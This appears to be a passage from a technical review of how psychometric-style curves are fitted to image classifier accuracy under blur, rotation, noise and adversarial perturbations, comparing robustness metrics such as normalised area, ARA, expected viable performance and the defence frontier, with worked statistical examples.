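Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, added random variation to the classifier's answers instead. They generated pictures on a scale from duck to rabbit and fitted logistic curves to the share of "rabbit" answers, using psignifit 4, a later version of Wichmann's software for these methods, for the human data. For each picture, they converted a classifier's scores into a probability of "rabbit" and drew one random answer with that probability. They repeated this to simulate as many participants as there were people.

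The method puts people and classifiers on the same scale, but it changes what the slope means. If a classifier gives "rabbit" a probability of 60% and "duck" 40%, its top label is always "rabbit", but the simulated participant answers "duck" on 40% of trials. The curve therefore describes the classifier's confidence rather than the labels it would assign.

### Goodness of fit

A fitting program returns a threshold even if the curve has the wrong shape. Wichmann and Hill check the fit with the deviance, which compares the fitted curve with one that passes through every point:

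D = 2 Σᵢ nᵢ [ yᵢ log(yᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log((1 − yᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)) ]

pᵢ is the accuracy on the fitted curve. If the curve gives 88% at some blur width but the classifier gets 90% of 1,000 images right, that point adds about 4 to the deviance. Chance variation around a correct curve adds about 1 per point on average.

To decide whether the total deviance is too large, the program simulates 10,000 experiments from the fitted curve and calculates the deviance of each. The fit is poor if the real deviance exceeds 97.5% of the simulated ones. The textbook shortcut of looking up the limit in a χ² table can fail badly with few trials per level. In one simulation with 240 levels and two trials at each, the shortcut rejected 90% of the data sets that it should have accepted.

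A fitted curve can have an acceptable overall deviance and still miss the data systematically. Wichmann and Hill fitted a Weibull function to data from a real experiment with ten levels and 50 trials per level, and the deviance fell near the middle of the simulated range. However, the points tended to lie above the curve where it was low and below it where it was high. The correlation between the residuals and the fitted values was −0.61, far stronger than chance would explain, so they rejected the Weibull function for those data.

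The choice between standard functions usually matters little near the middle of the curve, but more towards the ends. Wichmann and Hill show a Weibull, a logistic, a Gaussian and a Gumbel curve that are practically impossible to tell apart in a psychophysical experiment. The choice of function accounted for 0.1% of the variation in the width of the threshold's interval when they placed the threshold at F = 0.5, but 11% at F = 0.2. They therefore recommend placing the threshold at the halfway point.

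Classifier experiments are often large enough to reveal small differences in curve shape. In the blur example, the logistic and Weibull curves differ by 2.4 percentage points at a width of 1 pixel, which is about two standard errors with 1,000 images and seven with 10,000. With a very large test set, almost any simple formula will fail the deviance test, so the experimenter should also check whether the gaps between the curve and the data are large enough to matter.

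### Curves that fall and curves that rise again

The formula assumes that accuracy never rises as the perturbation grows, which is always true of worst-case accuracy. For worst-case accuracy, 1 − λ is the clean accuracy, and F(x) is the share of initially correct images that the classifier misclassifies under some perturbation of magnitude x or less.

The floor of a worst-case curve is usually below the guess rate, because the classifier has to be right under every perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 2.8%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A curve with γ fixed at 0.10 could not fit this result.

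A measured worst-case curve can still rise by accident, because a random search might find an error for some image among rotations of up to 10° but miss it among rotations of up to 20°. Counting any image that failed at a smaller limit as a failure at all larger ones prevents this.

Average-case accuracy has no such guarantee, but for blur there is a reason to expect it to fall. A blur of 3 pixels equals a blur of 2 pixels followed by another of √5 pixels, so the more blurred image contains no information missing from the less blurred one. An ideal observer could therefore never do better with more blur, although a real classifier might.

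Rotation is different because a larger angle does not necessarily reduce accuracy more. At 45°, the program has to interpolate the pixels and fill the empty corners, which make up about 17% of a square frame. At 90°, every pixel lands on a grid point and no corners are empty. Some objects, such as a handwritten 8, also look the same after a half turn. Accuracy can therefore fall towards 45° and partly recover near 90° or 180°.

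A single S-shaped curve cannot fit accuracy that falls and then recovers. The experimenter can either fit the curve only to the range where accuracy falls or plot the points without fitting a curve. Even without a recovery, accuracy may level off well above the guess rate, since a rotated image keeps most of its information. The curve's lower asymptote, γ, must then be estimated from the data, and it no longer measures guessing.

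### The horizontal axis

Degrees are the obvious unit for rotation and pixels for translation. Blur widths in pixels are comparable only between images of the same size. For example, a blur width of 2.2 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to 15.4 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

A logarithmic axis, as used for scaling, spaces equal ratios equally, so the step from 1 to 2 pixels of blur is as long as the step from 2 to 4. Unaltered images have zero blur, and zero has no logarithm, so the experimenter has to show their accuracy separately.

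The threshold converts easily from one axis to another. For example, a blur of 2.2 pixels is 1.14 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. But the curve's slope, its shape and the area under it all change. A logistic curve on a logarithmic axis is not logistic on a linear one, so a function may fit well on one axis and badly on the other.

A perceptual unit is meant to make equal steps look equally large to people. The measure 1 − VIF, which Hu, Salay and colleagues used for frost and brightness, puts several kinds of damage on one scale. But the same blur width can then have different magnitudes for two photographs, so the experimenter has to group the altered images by their measured magnitude. A threshold on this scale also does not specify how much camera blur is acceptable.

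### Five severities in ImageNet-C

Many researchers measure a coarse version of these curves without calling them psychometric. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains the ImageNet validation photographs altered by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, each at five fixed severities. Plotting accuracy against severity gives a curve with five points, or six with the unaltered photographs included.

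Each severity has 50,000 photographs, so the standard error of each accuracy score is at most about 0.2 percentage points. The spacing of the points is a bigger limitation. If the five severities were blur widths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels, the classifier in the blur example would score 88%, 61%, 24%, 12% and 10%. Most of the drop lies between the first and third points, and the last two are so close to guessing that they add little information about the threshold. Averaging the five scores, which gives 39%, loses the location of the drop.

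Severity is also only a rank. Fog at severity 3 may not be as hard to see through as blur at severity 3, and the steps between severities may be uneven within one kind of damage. A fitted threshold of "severity 2.3" has no physical meaning, so anyone fitting a curve should first replace the ranks with the actual settings, such as blur widths.

### PsyPhy

RichardWebster and colleagues used far more levels, testing 200 magnitudes of each type of damage to ImageNet photographs, including Gaussian blur. They spaced the smallest magnitudes most closely. They also rendered 40 three-dimensional objects by computer, which let them rotate the objects in space or resize them without cropping a photograph.

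Their program, PsyPhy, smooths the curve by averaging each point with its neighbours, 15 points at a time, rather than fitting a psychometric function. This assumes no particular shape, so it can show a curve that rises again after falling. But it provides no slope parameter or lapse rate, and it makes a sudden drop look more gradual.

The choice of images also affects the curves. For each class, PsyPhy starts from the image that the network labels correctly with the highest confidence, which RichardWebster and colleagues call the preferred view. They took the photographs from the training set to give each network the advantage of an expert. Accuracy therefore starts at its maximum, and errors on unaltered images largely disappear. The curves show how each network handles its easiest images, and two networks may start from different photographs of the same class.

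One study tested five networks from 2012 to 2014 on two tasks. In the easier task, the program checked which of two images produced an internal response in the network more similar to that of an altered image, so the guess rate was 50%. Shrinking a rendered object to 20% of its original size reduced accuracy to about 60% or lower for every network, although the object's structure was still clearly visible. In the harder task, the network chose among 1,000 labels. Rotating objects in three dimensions, which had caused only moderate drops in the easier task, now reduced accuracy to below 20% at some angles. The threshold therefore depends on both the network and the task.

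The five networks had similar curves, and VGG-19 did no better than the smaller VGG-16. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded that the training data, which all five shared, mattered more than the network design. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not vary the training data. Also, with only 40 rendered objects, the standard error of a single point can reach 8 percentage points, enough to hide moderate differences between networks.

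### Weibull curves for animals and vehicles

De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, fitted psychometric functions, using the same function for people and networks. Fourteen people and four networks classified 576 pictures as showing an animal or a vehicle. People saw each picture for 800 milliseconds. The researchers had adjusted the networks to the task with 3,130 other pictures.

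One of the alterations was a low-pass filter, which blurs a picture by removing fine detail. Its cut-off is measured in cycles per image, where one cycle is a pair of light and dark stripes. A cut-off of 11 removes every pattern with more than 11 such pairs across the picture. Accuracy rises with the cut-off because more detail remains, so a higher threshold means less tolerance of blur.

The researchers fitted Weibull functions, set the threshold at 80% correct, and calculated the intervals with 2,000 bootstrap samples. The thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms of the filter cut-off, since only that reading matches the range of filters tested. The last column converts them to cut-offs on this assumption.

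| Observer | Threshold | 95% interval | Cut-off, in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.43 | 3.22 to 3.61 | 11 |
| DenseNet-201 | 4.14 | 3.89 to 4.37 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.33 | 4.14 to 4.55 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 4.38 | 4.14 to 4.60 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 5.12 | 4.78 to 5.44 | 35 |

The three newer networks needed detail 1.6 to 1.9 times as fine as people did to reach the same accuracy. No network's interval overlaps the one for people. The human curve is based on only four filter settings, compared with 15 for the networks, but two of the four lie on either side of the threshold.

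The difference was larger for a high-pass filter, which removes coarse shapes and leaves fine outlines. People still reached 80% accuracy when the filter removed everything coarser than about 65 cycles per image, while the networks reached it only with cutoffs up to 11 to 14 cycles.

De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks relied too much on coarse patterns because these have the strongest contrast in natural photographs. They strengthened the fine detail in all the pictures, then adjusted and tested the networks again. The high-pass threshold of the three newer networks rose to between 36 and 38 cycles, much closer to people's. But these networks became less tolerant of blur, and their low-pass thresholds moved away from people's, to between 24 and 34 cycles.

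### Gompertz curves for random noise

The logistic function is symmetric, so accuracy approaches its upper and lower levels in the same way. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, used the asymmetric Gompertz function instead:

f(x) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(x − c)))

Here d is the lower level, a the upper level, b the growth rate, and c the point where the curve is steepest. A Gompertz curve is steepest 37% of the way from d to a, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The Gompertz curve therefore takes longer to level off at the top than to start rising. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is known as the Gumbel distribution.

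Levene and Harris plotted error rather than accuracy, so their curves rise with noise. They added Gaussian noise at 101 strengths to MNIST digits and to four small collections of health data. For MNIST, they measured error with the Brier score, which compares the network's probability for each digit with the right answer. This score can rise before any predicted label changes, because it also reflects lower confidence in the correct digit. At each noise strength, they took roughly the 95th percentile of the error across random draws and divided it by the error without noise.

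When every pixel received noise, the MNIST curve had a growth rate of 4.54 and was steepest at a noise strength of 0.40, measured in multiples of the pixels' standard deviation. The error had already doubled by 0.15. Levene and Harris suggest using the "knee", where the curve bends upwards most sharply, as a practical limit for classifiers. For MNIST, the knee was at 0.19, where the error was 2.8 times its original level.

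They judge the fit by R², the share of the variation in the points that the curve explains, which was at least 0.993 for every curve. However, R² is a weak test of the fit at small perturbations. Without noise, the ratio is 1 by definition, but the fitted parameters for MNIST give 0.63. R² is still 0.999 because the curve rises towards 31 times the original error, so a gap of 0.37 barely affects it. The measured points are therefore safer than the fitted curve for finding the noise strength at which the error starts to grow.

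## How does the curve show that one model is less robust than another?

Two models' curves can differ in height, steepness and threshold, and a model may look more robust by one of these measures and less robust by another. Calling one model less robust therefore requires a criterion. The choice depends on which perturbation sizes matter and on whether a model should get credit for its accuracy on unaltered images.

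### Two models under blur

Suppose two classifiers label the same images, from ten equally common classes, at five widths of Gaussian blur.

| Blur width σ, in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy of model B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these results:

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Less robust |
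|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve at every magnitude | – | – | Neither (the curves cross near σ = 2.17) |
| Accuracy at σ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | B |
| Accuracy at σ = 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| Blur at which accuracy falls to 75% | 1.50 | 0.83 | B |
| Blur at which accuracy falls to 50% | 2.33 | 2.44 | A |
| Share of clean accuracy lost by σ = 2 | 37% | 28% | A |
| Mean accuracy (area divided by range) | 0.588 | 0.555 | B |
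| Normalised area | 0.618 | 0.694 | A |

Under the strictest criterion, a model is less robust than another if its curve is lower at every magnitude. This does not require deciding which blur widths matter, and the result is the same on a linear and a logarithmic axis. But the criterion cannot rank models whose curves cross, and it mixes robustness with clean accuracy. A model that scores 60% at every blur width counts as less robust than one that falls from 95% to 65%, although blur does not reduce the first model's accuracy.

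Comparing accuracy at one magnitude is useful when the user knows the conditions. If a camera blurs its pictures by 1 pixel, A is the better choice, and accuracy at 3 pixels doesn't matter. Comparing thresholds requires choosing an accuracy level, and the table shows that the models rank in opposite orders at 75% and 50%. The relative loss also depends on the magnitude chosen. By σ = 1, A has lost 5% of its clean accuracy and B has lost 7.5%, so A has the smaller loss at that magnitude.

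The mean accuracy gives every blur width in the tested range the same weight. If half of a user's pictures are sharp, 30% have a blur of 1 pixel, 15% of 2 pixels and 5% of 3 pixels, the expected accuracy on those pictures is 85% for A and 73% for B. RichardWebster and colleagues summarised their curves by the mean accuracy because it assumes no particular curve shape. They warned that blur has no natural maximum, so the mean depends on the largest width the experimenter chooses. The normalised area also depends on that choice. If the test stopped at 1 pixel, A would have the larger normalised area, 0.974 compared with 0.963 for B.

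Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two quantities. The mean accuracy and a threshold at a fixed level measure how accurate a model is on perturbed images. The relative loss and the normalised area measure how much of its own accuracy it keeps. A user choosing a model usually needs the first quantity, while a researcher studying what blur does to a network may need the second.

For worst-case accuracy, all these criteria summarise the same set of distances. An image's distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model is wrong from the start. The area under the whole curve is the mean distance, and the 50% threshold is the median. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends continuing the curve until accuracy reaches zero, and names the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without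 a size limit. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) finds each image's distance by binary search over the perturbation budget.

### Normalised area

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to compare networks that do different tasks. With the same training, a ResNet-50 reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST curve therefore starts higher and would have the larger area even if both networks lost the same share of their accuracy. To remove this head start, they divided the area by clean accuracy:

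R = 1 / ( f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀) ) × ∫ f(ε) dε, integrated from ε₀ to ε₁

Here f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of size ε, and the range normally starts at ε₀ = 0. R is 1 if accuracy never falls and close to 0 if accuracy drops to almost zero at once. They also defined the relative change at a single size, C = (f(ε) − f(ε₀)) / f(ε₀), and showed that its average over the range is R − 1.

They preferred a ratio to a difference because the same drop in accuracy can be a small loss for one model and a large loss for another, relative to where each started. A model that falls from 95% to 85% and one that falls from 20% to 10% both lose ten percentage points, but the first loses about a tenth of its accuracy and the second loses half.

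### Digits, objects and blended images

Kunhardt and colleagues used LeNet (a small design from 1989), ResNet-50, and a simple network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They trained 20 copies of each network on each task, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights every time. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so the same network could take digits or photographs.

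MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ both in their images and in what the network has to name. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit, each at half its brightness. They trained some networks to name the digit in the blended image and others to name the object. They then attacked every network with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3. The table gives the mean R of fully trained networks.

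| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blended, naming the digit | Blended, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

LeNet showed the same pattern, with an R of 0.521 on MNIST and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. On blended images, networks that named the digit scored several times as high as networks that named the object. Since both groups saw the same kind of image, the task must affect R.

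Kunhardt and colleagues also concluded that the images matter, because R for naming a digit was much lower on blended images than on plain ones. Clean accuracy was about the same in both cases, so dividing by it did not cause the difference. But blending halves the contrast of the digit, so a budget of 0.1 is as large relative to the digit as a budget of 0.2 on plain MNIST. If accuracy on plain digits is close to zero beyond 0.3, the lower contrast alone would halve the MNIST scores, to 0.286 and 0.156. The measured scores on blended images are 0.296 and 0.150, so the photograph behind the digit may have had little further effect.

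The lowest scores also give little information about the shape of the curve. The smallest budget above zero was 0.0125, and even if accuracy is zero from there on, the straight line down from clean accuracy adds 0.021 to R. The score of 0.023 is barely higher, so it shows only that accuracy was almost zero by the first test point.

### One-step attacks, rebounds and chance

FGSM, a one-step attack, often misses errors that a longer search would find. Kunhardt and colleagues considered it sufficient because it fooled their networks easily and they were not testing a defence. Their results support the broad finding that accuracy collapses, but not claims about small differences between networks. The mean R of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s rose from 0.076 to 0.139 between the 100th and 125th passes through the training data. The networks may have become more robust, or the attack may have become less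 effective against them.

Some of the CIFAR-10 curves also rise again at large ε, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to very large perturbations saturating the image and pushing accuracy towards chance. True worst-case accuracy never rises with ε, so a rise means that the attack missed errors it had already found at a smaller ε. The rise also adds area under the curve, which increases R unless the researcher counts an image misclassified at one ε as misclassified at every larger ε.

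R is also hard to compare between tasks with different guess rates, such as 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. Kunhardt and colleagues suggest using d′ instead, a measure from signal detection theory, which models decisions under noise. In the standard model, the observer gets a noisy score for each possible answer and picks the highest. The correct answer's score is on average d′ standard deviations above the others. A d′ of roughly 0.95 corresponds to 75% accuracy with two choices and about 33% with ten.

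This correction suits random noise and blur better than attacks, which can push accuracy below chance and make d′ negative even though the model's answers are not random. It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but a blurred cat looks more like a dog than like a ship.

### Does dividing by clean accuracy reward a weak model?

A classifier that always answers "bird" has an accuracy of 10% at every magnitude, so its normalised area is 1, the best possible score.

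A less extreme case shows the same problem. Model C labels 95 of 100 images correctly when they are sharp. It keeps the right label up to a blur of 3 pixels on 80 easy images, but only up to 1 pixel on 15 hard ones. Model D performs identically on the easy images but gets the hard ones wrong even when they are sharp. Over a range of 4 pixels, C's normalised area is (80 × 3 + 15 × 1)/(95 × 4) = 0.67, and D's is (80 × 3)/(80 × 4) = 0.75. D scores higher even though, at every blur level, C correctly labels every image that D does.

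This is because the normalised area of a worst-case curve covers only the images that a model labels correctly when they are unaltered. For a weak model, these are the easy images, which also tend to stay correctly labelled under more blur. One remedy is to compare the models only on images that both label correctly when unaltered. C and D then both score 0.75.

Correct guesses also raise the normalised area more for the model with lower clean accuracy. Under very heavy blur, both A and B in the first example would fall to the guess rate of 10%. As the tested range grows, the normalised area approaches the guess rate divided by clean accuracy, which is 0.105 for A and 0.125 for B. With a wide enough range, B scores higher only because its clean accuracy is lower. Subtracting the guess rate from every accuracy before dividing removes this effect.

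Setting the threshold at half of clean accuracy has the same effect as dividing a model's accuracy by its clean accuracy. Both can make an inaccurate model look robust, because a model that performs poorly throughout has little accuracy to lose. Nicholson found this problem in networks that decide whether two pictures show the same pedestrian, where a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet came out as very robust. Nicholson therefore recommends reading the threshold together with clean accuracy.

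Dividing by clean accuracy is still useful for finding out how images and tasks affect a network, as Kunhardt and colleagues wanted to do. For choosing between two models on the same task, the unnormalised curve is safer, because the user needs correct answers and dividing removes differences in clean accuracy.

### Curves that cross

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing accuracy at a single ε with the whole curve. They plot error instead of accuracy, so their robustness curve rises from the clean error towards 1. They also define a margin curve, which plots the share of images whose predicted label changes within ε. The margin curve starts at zero for every model, which removes differences in clean accuracy without any division, but the classifier that always answers "bird" again gets a perfect result.

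They mainly asked how much the curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ only stretches or compresses the horizontal axis. For other classifiers, the shape can change too. For example, they placed points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a curved boundary. The ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at ε = 1, while the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps because the points' ℓ∞ distances vary. They studied only linear and quadratic classifiers and left deep networks to later work.

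In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested small neural networks. The table shows worst-case accuracy at three ℓ∞ budgets, calculated from their CIFAR-10 error rates. All the training methods except the standard one aim to make the network robust, and the two margin methods do so by pushing class boundaries away from the training images.

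| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable error bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin method with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin method for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, though by only one point at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use, so someone could report either result by choosing a suitable ε.

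Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how often two curves can cross. In a simple example, images are points on a line, with one class on the left and the other on the right. The first classifier cuts the line close to the left group, and the second cuts it close to the right group. If the left group has points at distances of 1 and 4 from the first cut, and the right group has points at distances of 2 and 3 from the second, the first classifier has more errors for budgets ε between 1 and 2, and the second has more between 3 and 4. Adding points can produce any number of reversals. Two models may therefore rank differently at budgets between the ones tested, although real curves are usually much smoother than these.

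A single budget also gives researchers a target to train for. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the curves of models trained at ε = 0.1 changed slope at about that value. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundaries just past the budget, which would improve the published figure without making the model much more robust. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

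Even a whole curve should cover a sensible range of perturbation budgets. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, which was 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. The image halfway between the closest CIFAR-10 pair is about 0.135 from each, so no classifier can be robust on both images at a budget of 0.135. The range of 0 to 0.3 that Kunhardt and colleagues used for both datasets is therefore harsher for CIFAR-10. A budget below these distances can still be too large. Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to 21% of MNIST digits within a budget of 0.3. This is possible well below 0.88 because an altered digit need not match any existing image.

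### Area above a minimum accuracy

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) introduced the Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA), the area between a model's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The range ends where the model does no better than the naive classifier, so the experimenter does not have to choose an upper limit. Woods et al. measure the size of an image change as its ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, so a change from all black to all white has size 1 at any resolution.

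If a curve falls in a straight line, the ARA is half of S × (A − N), where S is the magnitude at which the model stops being useful, A is its clean accuracy and N is the naive accuracy. Doubling S and halving A − N therefore leaves the ARA unchanged. For example, if N is 10%, a model with 90% clean accuracy and S = 0.03 gets an ARA of 0.012, and so does one with 50% clean accuracy and S = 0.06.

Woods and colleagues compared their own CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Their network had a lower clean accuracy (68.4% against 90.9%) but a larger ARA (0.0197 against 0.0124). The adversarially trained network is more accurate until the curves cross at a magnitude of about 0.013, or about 0.7 in ordinary ℓ2 units. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, so the larger area comes from perturbations that most evaluations don't include.

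McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that the ARA gives credit for accuracy too low to be useful. They give the example of a machine that reads handwriting on mail and costs more than it saves if its error rate is above 5%, which makes the difference between 60% and 40% accuracy irrelevant. Their measure, expected viable performance, sets a minimum accuracy τ and counts the full area under the curve only up to the point where accuracy first falls below τ.

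With τ = 50%, models A and B from the blur example score 1.86 and 1.67. B stays above 50% accuracy over a slightly wider range of blur, but A scores higher because it is more accurate over most of that range. The older ROBY measure would rank B higher because it divides the length of the acceptable range by the length of the whole tested range, without accounting for how accurate the model is within the acceptable range.

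The application should determine τ. As a default, McCoppin and colleagues suggest an accuracy moderately above chance, which gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. The 1,000-class threshold excludes almost nothing, since a model that is wrong on 98% of photographs still counts as viable.

The choice changed the result for real networks. McCoppin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, and set τ to 70%. Training with an attack budget of 0.5 gave a higher score than training with larger budgets. The larger budgets improved accuracy mainly where it was already below 70%, and reduced it for small perturbations. By their account, this trade-off would count as an improvement under the ARA.

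### The defence frontier

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested how often the choice of perturbation budget ε changes the ranking of published models. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and ten robust ImageNet models at ten budgets, with 1,000 images from each dataset. Under ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places somewhere in the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞ perturbations on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

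These numbers overstate how unstable the rankings are. With 1,000 images, the standard error of one accuracy can reach 1.6 points, and several models are closer together than that, so some will swap places by chance. At very large budgets, most models have near-zero accuracy, so their order means little. But some reversals are substantial. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 70.3% and one trained against three norms together scored 58.9%, but the second model scored higher at larger budgets.

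To rank models without choosing ε, Scionis and colleagues combine them into an imaginary best model. For each image, they find the smallest perturbation that fools each real model, and keep the largest of these distances. The curve for these distances is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve as a share of the area under the frontier:

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

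Suppose one model withstands perturbations up to 0.3 on the first of two images and 0.1 on the second, and another withstands 0.2 and 0.4. The frontier takes the larger distance on each image, 0.3 and 0.4, so its mean is 0.35. The models' means are 0.2 and 0.3, so their indices are 57% and 86%.

Every model in the comparison has the same denominator, so the index ranks them in the same order as the plain area. It does not correct for clean accuracy, and it makes the same assumptions as the area about which budgets matter. Its advantage is that its scale is easier to read, since a value of 86% shows how close a model comes to the best result on each image. Adding a stronger model to the pool lowers the other models' index values but never changes their order.

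The two CIFAR-10 models whose curves cross have almost equal indices, 59.5% and 60.4%, although the models are 11 points apart at a budget of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show where along the curve a model is strong, and say that users should consider which sizes matter to them.

### When the attack decides the ranking

Every worst-case curve measured with an attack is an upper bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy, and the size of the gap may differ between models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 image networks with 10 steps and then with 200. A network's accuracy after the short attack did not predict how much further it would fall under the long one (rank correlation −0.006). Two models with similar accuracy under a short attack can therefore differ widely under a longer one.

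Scionis and colleagues use the upper bound to save work. They attack a new model with 4,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They reject the model if its curve is already below that of an established model attacked with 12,000 queries, because further queries can only lower the curve. In one such case, the rejected model's curve was lower at every ℓ∞ budget.

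This shows which model would do worse under their full attack, but not which has the lower true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might still break the established model. A strict proof requires an attack on one model and a certificate for the other. Li and colleagues report both for ImageNet. For blur, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack (8.2%) was far below the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy (51.6%), so the ordinary network is less robust on those test images, barring a small chance that the certificates are wrong. For rotation, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was above the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, so the results don't show which is less robust.

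### From norms to rotation and blur

Most of this work covers only norm-bounded perturbations. Kunhardt and colleagues and Risse and colleagues used no other kind. Woods and colleagues tested only ℓ2, McCoppin and colleagues tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞, Göpfert and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Scionis and colleagues compared those three and ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. Scionis and colleagues note that their method could include other perturbations because it needs only one distance per image. In the studies compared here, only RichardWebster and colleagues and Nicholson applied their criteria to transformations such as blur, scaling, rotation and translation.

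The formulas also apply to worst-case curves for rotation or shift, because each image has a smallest angle or shift that causes an error. In average-case curves, a model can misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one, so the image has no single distance and the area no longer equals a mean distance. Accuracy can also rise above its starting value, so the normalised area could exceed 1. Unlike blur, though, rotation has a natural maximum of 180°.

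### Testing a difference on the same images

A difference between two measured curves may be due to the choice of test images. When both models label the same images, the statistical test should compare the models image by image, because hard images lower both curves together.

At σ = 2 in the blur example, A scores 60% and B scores 58%. If each model were tested on a different set of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Suppose instead that both models label the same 1,000 images, and that both are right on 540, only A on 60, only B on 40, and neither on 360. McNemar's test ignores the 900 images that both models get right or both get wrong, because they don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, the other 100 would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5. A split of 60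 to 40 is two standard deviations from even, which is borderline evidence that A is better.

The bootstrap is simpler for comparing thresholds or areas, because each depends on several points on the curve. Each round draws a random set of images, recomputes both models' curves on that same set and records the difference in threshold or area. If the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of images. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because it ignores that both models were tested on the same images and can miss a clear difference.

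In the example, 1,000 images are enough to establish that the curves cross. A leads by 15 points at σ = 0 and B leads by 10 points at σ = 3, and both gaps are several times their standard error. The 50% thresholds differ by only 0.11 pixels, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 without pairing. Showing that A has the lower threshold would require a larger test set or strongly correlated results on the same images.

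A researcher comparing whole curves can say that one model is lower at every tested magnitude if the difference is statistically significant at each of them, with no further correction. Saying that it is lower at some magnitude requires a correction for the number of tests. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 25%, and testing each at the 1% level lowers that limit to 5%. The researcher should also choose the criterion for robustness before seeing the curves, since A and B can each come out as more robust under several criteria.

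These tests account for variation between images but not between training runs. To show that one training method gives less robust models than another, researchers need to train several networks with each method. Kunhardt and colleagues compared groups of 20 networks with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to differ in spread. With that many networks, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Training the one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10 before MNIST raised its R from 0.313 to 0.321. This difference is about 27 standard errors but would hardly matter to anyone using the network.

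## How do the curves of people and models compare?

To compare a person's curve with a model's, an experimenter has to give the person and the model the same images and the same list of possible answers. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) designed an experiment for this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, and several later studies copied its design.

ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dog breeds alone, but most people would call the animal a dog. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some of the 1,000 classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and clock, which gives a guess rate of 6.25%. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 200 milliseconds, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks pass an image through their layers once, in one direction, whereas areas of the brain also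 send signals back to earlier ones. The short exposure and the mask, which interrupts the brain's processing of the photograph, limit this feedback.

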